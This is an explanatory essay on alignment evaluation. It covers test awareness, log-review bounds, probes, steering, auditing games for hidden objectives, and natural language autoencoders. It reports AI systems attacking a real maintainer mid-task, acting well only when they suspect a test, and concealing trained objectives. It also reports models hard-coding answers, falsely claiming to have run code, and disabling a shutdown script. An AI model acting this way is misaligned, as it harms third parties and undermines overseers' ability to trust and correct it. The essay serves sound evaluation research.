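| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
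| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither model attacked, but the reasons given in their reasoning differed. Opus 5.5's reasoning mostly described an attack as wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5's mostly described it as too difficult. If attacking became easier, GPT-5.5's attack rate would probably rise more.

The rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, but Järviniemi and colleagues can't confidently attribute this to better alignment, because the newer Claude models may simply be better at recognising this kind of test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so much more often. Both explanations could be partly true.

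Awareness can also have the opposite effect, because a model that treats its targets as imaginary may attack more freely than it would in reality. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were made up, so its 32% may overstate what it would do on the real internet. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs, and the other models in less than 10%. All of these figures depend on what the models wrote in their reasoning, which may leave out some of what influenced them.

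In another experiment, the researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work, then resumed the original incident just before the attack. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the software's maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run observed, although when asked separately, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

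Five other models showed a smaller gap between their answers and their actions. Asking these models whether the attack was acceptable would therefore have predicted poorly what they did in the middle of a long task. This is another case of trials that don't resemble use, even though the questions were about the right situation.

### More realistic tests and records of real use

One way to address these problems is to remove the cues that reveal a test, as Petri's realism classifier and Dish add-on are designed to do. Even if models then mention tests less often, they may still treat a situation as a possible test.

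Testers can also give good and bad results different weight. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 said that a real person was part of a simulation, so a model with this belief may also behave badly outside simulations. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model suspects an alignment test, because it may be behaving well due to that suspicion.

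Another reply is to examine what models do outside tests. Records of real use contain the inputs that people actually send, including the ones that testers did not think of, and there can be enough of them to reveal very rare behaviours. At 10 million uses a day, a failure with a probability of one in a million happens about ten times daily. Someone still has to detect it. If reviewers catch only a share *s* of failures and find none in *n* randomly chosen records, the upper bound becomes

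*p* ≈ 3/(*s* × *n*)

If reviewers find no failures in 300,000 records and would have noticed every one, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about one in 100,000. If they would notice only one failure in ten, the bound is about one in 10,000.

Even a very large review of transcripts can miss incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. It later discovered that it had overlooked a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

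This result is reassuring about the records searched, but four in 481 million is not a failure rate, because most of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access and the model therefore had little chance to break into anything real. The collection also included tests and training runs, so the result can't simply be extended to customers' use. The reviewer was itself a Claude model and might share some of the blind spots of the models it was checking.

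A model's explanations can also mislead a reviewer. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its target was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the project's maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. In an earlier incident at Anthropic, similar reasoning would probably have led the company's monitor to let the behaviour pass. Reviewers therefore need to judge the actions separately from the model's account of them.

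A limited release can provide some records of real use before the full release, although the first users may differ from later ones.

### The assumption that the future will resemble the past

The broadest reply is that underdetermination affects every conclusion drawn from experience. No drug trial proves that the next patient will react like the previous ones. People rely on such evidence because they assume the world is regular enough for tested cases to be informative about untested ones. A researcher who looks inside a network and finds a mechanism on some inputs also has to assume that it works the same way on others.

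This reply succeeds against the claim that behavioural tests show nothing. It is a weaker defence of any particular test, because the assumption is more reasonable in some cases than in others. Unlike a drug in a trial, a language model can respond to signs that it is being tested. The assumption is also riskier when a model is given new tools or much longer tasks than when the same model answers the same kinds of question next week.

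Developers can partly check whether models behave in tests as they do in real use. Before a release, they could use their tests to predict how often each behaviour will occur, then compare the predictions with records of real use. If the predictions were accurate for several models in a row, developers would have good reason to trust the tests for the next model, unless it was much better at recognising when it was being tested.

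## Using selected evidence from inside the model

To find out whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test, an evaluator would just need to find the model's representation of "this is a test", if it has one, and check whether it was active. This approach falls between cataloguing everything the model has learned and studying its behaviour alone. The evaluator chooses a question first, then looks inside the model for the few representations relevant to it.

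Behavioural scores alone can miss serious problems. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, points out that when Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus that cheated on its tasks, the model still passed the company's automated alignment tests, and its overall score improved slightly.

### Probes, steering and comparing versions

A *linear probe* is a small detector for one property. To build one, a researcher:

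1. collects examples with and without the property, such as sentences about river banks and savings banks
2. runs the model on them and records the activations *x* at one layer
3. finds the weights *w* and offset *b* that bring σ(*w* · *x* + *b*) as close as possible to 1 for examples with the property and 0 for the rest
4. checks the probe on new examples.

In the toy model introduced at the start, *w* = (1, −1) and *b* = 0 would give σ(2) ≈ 0.88 for "river bank" and σ(−2) ≈ 0.12 for "savings bank".

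A probe for one layer of Qwen3.5-27B has 5,121 numbers, compared with about 10 trillion for a billion-feature dictionary. Probes take little enough compute for Anthropic to run one on every request to Fable 5.1. But a probe can find only a property that someone thought to label, and its success shows that the information is present but doesn't show that the model uses it.

*Steering* tests whether a representation affects the output. The researcher:

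1. writes pairs of prompts that differ in the property
2. subtracts the average activations for one side from those for the other, which gives a *steering vector* *v*
3. adds a multiple of *v* while the model is running, so that *x* becomes *x* + α*v*
4. compares the output with that of the unsteered model, and with the effect of a random vector of the same size.

In the toy model, *v* is (3, 1) − (1, 3) = (2, −2), which is twice the direction (1, −1). The random vector is a useful control because any large change to the activations can disrupt a model.

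*Model comparison*, or *model diffing*, looks for what changed between two versions of a model, for example before and after extra training. The researcher:

1. gives both versions the same texts
2. subtracts one version's activations from the other's at each token
3. looks for differences that recur across texts and tries to interpret them, for instance by using them as steering vectors.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which Minder and colleagues gave this job to an AI agent. The agent identified the subject of the extra training significantly more accurately than methods that could only prompt the model. Comparing the two versions means the researcher doesn't have to explain everything they share, but it can't reveal a problem that both have.

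### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an *auditing game* to test whether investigators could discover an objective that a model had learned to conceal. Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a second network that scores responses. The audited model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, had learned to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, even when this was bad for the user.

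*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers built the model. They first trained it on text that included documents about an invented University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide why.

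Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to draw out the objective, and searches of the data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find the objective.

This result suggests that behavioural evidence alone may be enough to find odd habits but not their cause. A tester might well notice chocolate in an omelette recipe, but would have trouble connecting it with missing medical advice. A tester who knew the cause could look for other things that reward models might favour.

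But only one team worked without inside access, and it lacked both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from the game which of the two mattered more. Later work suggests that the data mattered a lot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a follow-up in which Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked partly as a complicated search engine for incriminating text.

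Developers have their own training data, so this advantage is realistic for them, but outside evaluators seldom have it. A real hidden objective might also develop without any document describing it.

### When better prompts beat inside access

A single model is a narrow test, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 by training each of 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. The behaviours included flattery, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

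| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with many generated openings | 51.6% |
| No extra tool | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only inputs and outputs, although they need more control over the format of the text than an ordinary chat window provides. In one case, a model had learned to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the agent had the model write the *user's* side of a conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to identify the behaviour. None of the tools that examined the model's internals helped the agent find it.

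Access to a model's internals helped with some models. For those that had learned a behaviour from documents describing it and were trained less strongly against confessing, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with a tool that used activations. For models trained more strongly against confessing, such tools lowered the success rate by about 4 percentage points.

The same three black-box techniques did no better than plain chat when the agent had to write its own prompts, so most of their advantage came from a second model that generated many varied prompts. Better support might also improve the tools that use activations, so the results don't establish that black-box evidence is better.

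The agents also failed to use some good evidence. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected answers, a sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering also did harm, because it often made models report faults they didn't have.

All 14 behaviours came from deliberate, narrow training, which tends to leave clearer traces inside a model than a problem that develops gradually, so the benchmark may overstate how useful inside access would be in a real audit. However, Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game, by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

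### Translating activations into plain language

Probes and steering need a question in advance. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) instead produces a description of whatever an activation seems to contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model under study:

1. The *verbaliser* receives an activation *h* and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The *reconstructor* sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation, which gives *ĥ*.
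3. Training rewards the pair for making ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² small.

If another network can rebuild an activation from a description, the description should contain much of the same information. The NLAs in the study explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. Running them takes a lot of compute because each activation needs about 500 tokens of description, so researchers usually apply them only to selected parts of a long transcript.

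The NLA's descriptions helped researchers trace a fault found in testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the user's message mentioned vodka. This made the researchers suspect faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

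The researchers also gave an NLA to AI agents investigating the model from the auditing game. Some agents identified the hidden objective without access to the training data, which had not been reliably possible with earlier tools. The NLA's training text did not include the invented Oxford documents, but both halves of the NLA started as copies of the model, which had learned from those documents.

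This partly answers the doubt about training data, but the researchers applied the NLA to a layer where earlier work had already found a relevant feature, an advantage that a real auditor would lack. NLAs trained on a later layer revealed some individual preferences but not the idea of exploiting reward models. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. It mainly helped them connect those habits to a common cause.

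### Descriptions that are invented

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Training rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows how much the two can differ. Before the main training, developers teach the verbaliser to write descriptions by giving it examples from Claude. The researchers trained one NLA for the small model Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary examples and another with examples that Claude had deliberately made false.

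| | Ordinary examples | False examples |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 70% | 68% |
| Plausible statements after training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that learned from false examples rebuilt the activations almost as well as the other NLA, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a description is true. One possible explanation is that both NLAs usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that this detail carries most of the information the reconstructor needs.

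Training did remove some kinds of nonsense. When every example ended with a call to destroy Carthage, the phrase disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor.

This was a small, old model with little training data, and larger NLAs do better. For Opus 4.6, 64% of statements about the theme of a text were plausible, but only 24% of statements about specific details were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise readers to trust themes more than details, and to give more weight to statements that recur over several tokens. They tested this advice on statements about the text, which anyone can check directly, unlike statements about what the model "believed".

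The researchers checked indirectly whether the model believed it was being tested. They took 50 descriptions from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them referred to a test. This rule could easily cause false alarms. If each description had a 1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, independently of the others, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would be flagged (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions were flagged, and both were conversations about designing tests.

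The rate was above 5% for ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never wrote that it was being tested. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic generally lowered the rate or left it unchanged. This is good evidence that NLAs can detect some unspoken awareness of being tested, but it doesn't show that a rate of 20% means the model suspected a test 20% of the time.

### What Anthropic found inside Mythos 5.1

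Anthropic used an NLA to check the alignment results for Claude Mythos 5.1. A Claude-based investigator compared transcripts that the company's monitoring had already flagged as concerning with descriptions of the activations, looking for places where they differed. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them.

The system card lists ten patterns. In some, the model seemed to recognise a test without mentioning it, and then either behaved well or took a forbidden action anyway. In others, it seemed to settle on a harmful action before reasoning about whether to take it, or to represent the user as having given permission when the user had not.

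In one simulated conversation lasting many months, the model talked with a user who had become dependent on it. The model behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and repeatedly encouraging contact with friends and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but one description of the model's activations called it a "reward-model scoring example". This is some reason to doubt that the model would be as careful with a real user.

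In the other example, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version won decisively "in my runs". It could not run code in that session, so the transcript alone proves the statement false. The NLA adds evidence about whether the model made a mistake or knowingly fabricated the result. One description included the words "never actually ran it in the session", referring to the model. But an NLA can draw its own inferences from an activation, so this does not prove that the model represented its statement as false.

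Anthropic concluded that the patterns resembled those in earlier models and that none indicated a significant misalignment concern. The findings make the good behavioural scores a little less reassuring, because they show that a model can treat a conversation as a test without writing that it is one. They can't show how much to adjust any score, because the activations all came from an early snapshot of the model and a sample of flagged transcripts can't show how common each pattern is.

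### Google DeepMind gives up on full reverse-engineering

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it would stop aiming for a complete account of how networks work and instead concentrate on specific safety problems. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, explained the change the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers compared its activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted the difference, a single steering vector, while the model ran. Some misaligned behaviour then returned, at a rate of roughly 8%. Years of work on complete explanations of neural networks had contributed almost nothing to this method.

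The other reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which the team had studied for most of 2024. For months, the team improved the autoencoders' scores for reconstructing activations without learning whether the autoencoders were useful. On practical tasks, they were good at suggesting unexpected explanations for what a model was doing, but simple probes and steering vectors worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. This may be partly because the autoencoders' dictionaries of features were incomplete, while researchers can train a probe for a concept that has no feature of its own.

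Nanda now recommends choosing a *proxy task*, a measurable problem in today's models that stands in for a problem expected in future ones. For example, researchers who want future models to behave naturally in tests can try to stop a current model from treating a scenario as a test. Nanda also recommends starting with the simplest method that might work, which is often prompting the model or reading its written reasoning.

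The team followed this rule when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a set of mathematics problems, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The model's reasoning suggested that this behaviour, which looked like self-preservation, came from confusion over conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers stated that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They did not need to examine its activations.

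### Does competing with simple methods crowd out understanding?

Critics of this approach argued in 2026 that it confuses improving a model's safety score with explaining the model, although a method can do either without the other. If researchers have to beat simple prompting on a chosen task, they will drop methods that explain a lot but score badly. Such methods start at a disadvantage because working with activations takes more effort than writing prompts.

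The critics cite NLAs as an example. The verbaliser is a large network that nobody fully understands, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that they can't tell which part of an activation led to a given statement. An NLA may help an auditor win an auditing game without making the model's computation any easier to understand.

OpenAI's small sparse models support the critics' case. They need so much computation that they would compare poorly with prompting in almost any test, but researchers used one of their circuits to predict a mistake that ordinary models also make.

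The DeepMind team replies that proxy tasks, such as predicting a new failure or finding a hidden objective, can also measure understanding. It thinks some researchers should continue with more ambitious work. This reply is reasonable as long as the people judging the research count a correct prediction as a success, even when a method that takes less work could have found the same failure.

An evaluator deciding whether a model is safe to release has less reason to make that allowance. If 50 well-chosen prompts would reveal a problem as reliably as a month of work on activations, the evaluator should use the prompts. Evidence from inside the model is worth the effort when prompts leave two explanations open, such as a mistake and a deliberate falsehood, and a probe or steering experiment could help decide between them.
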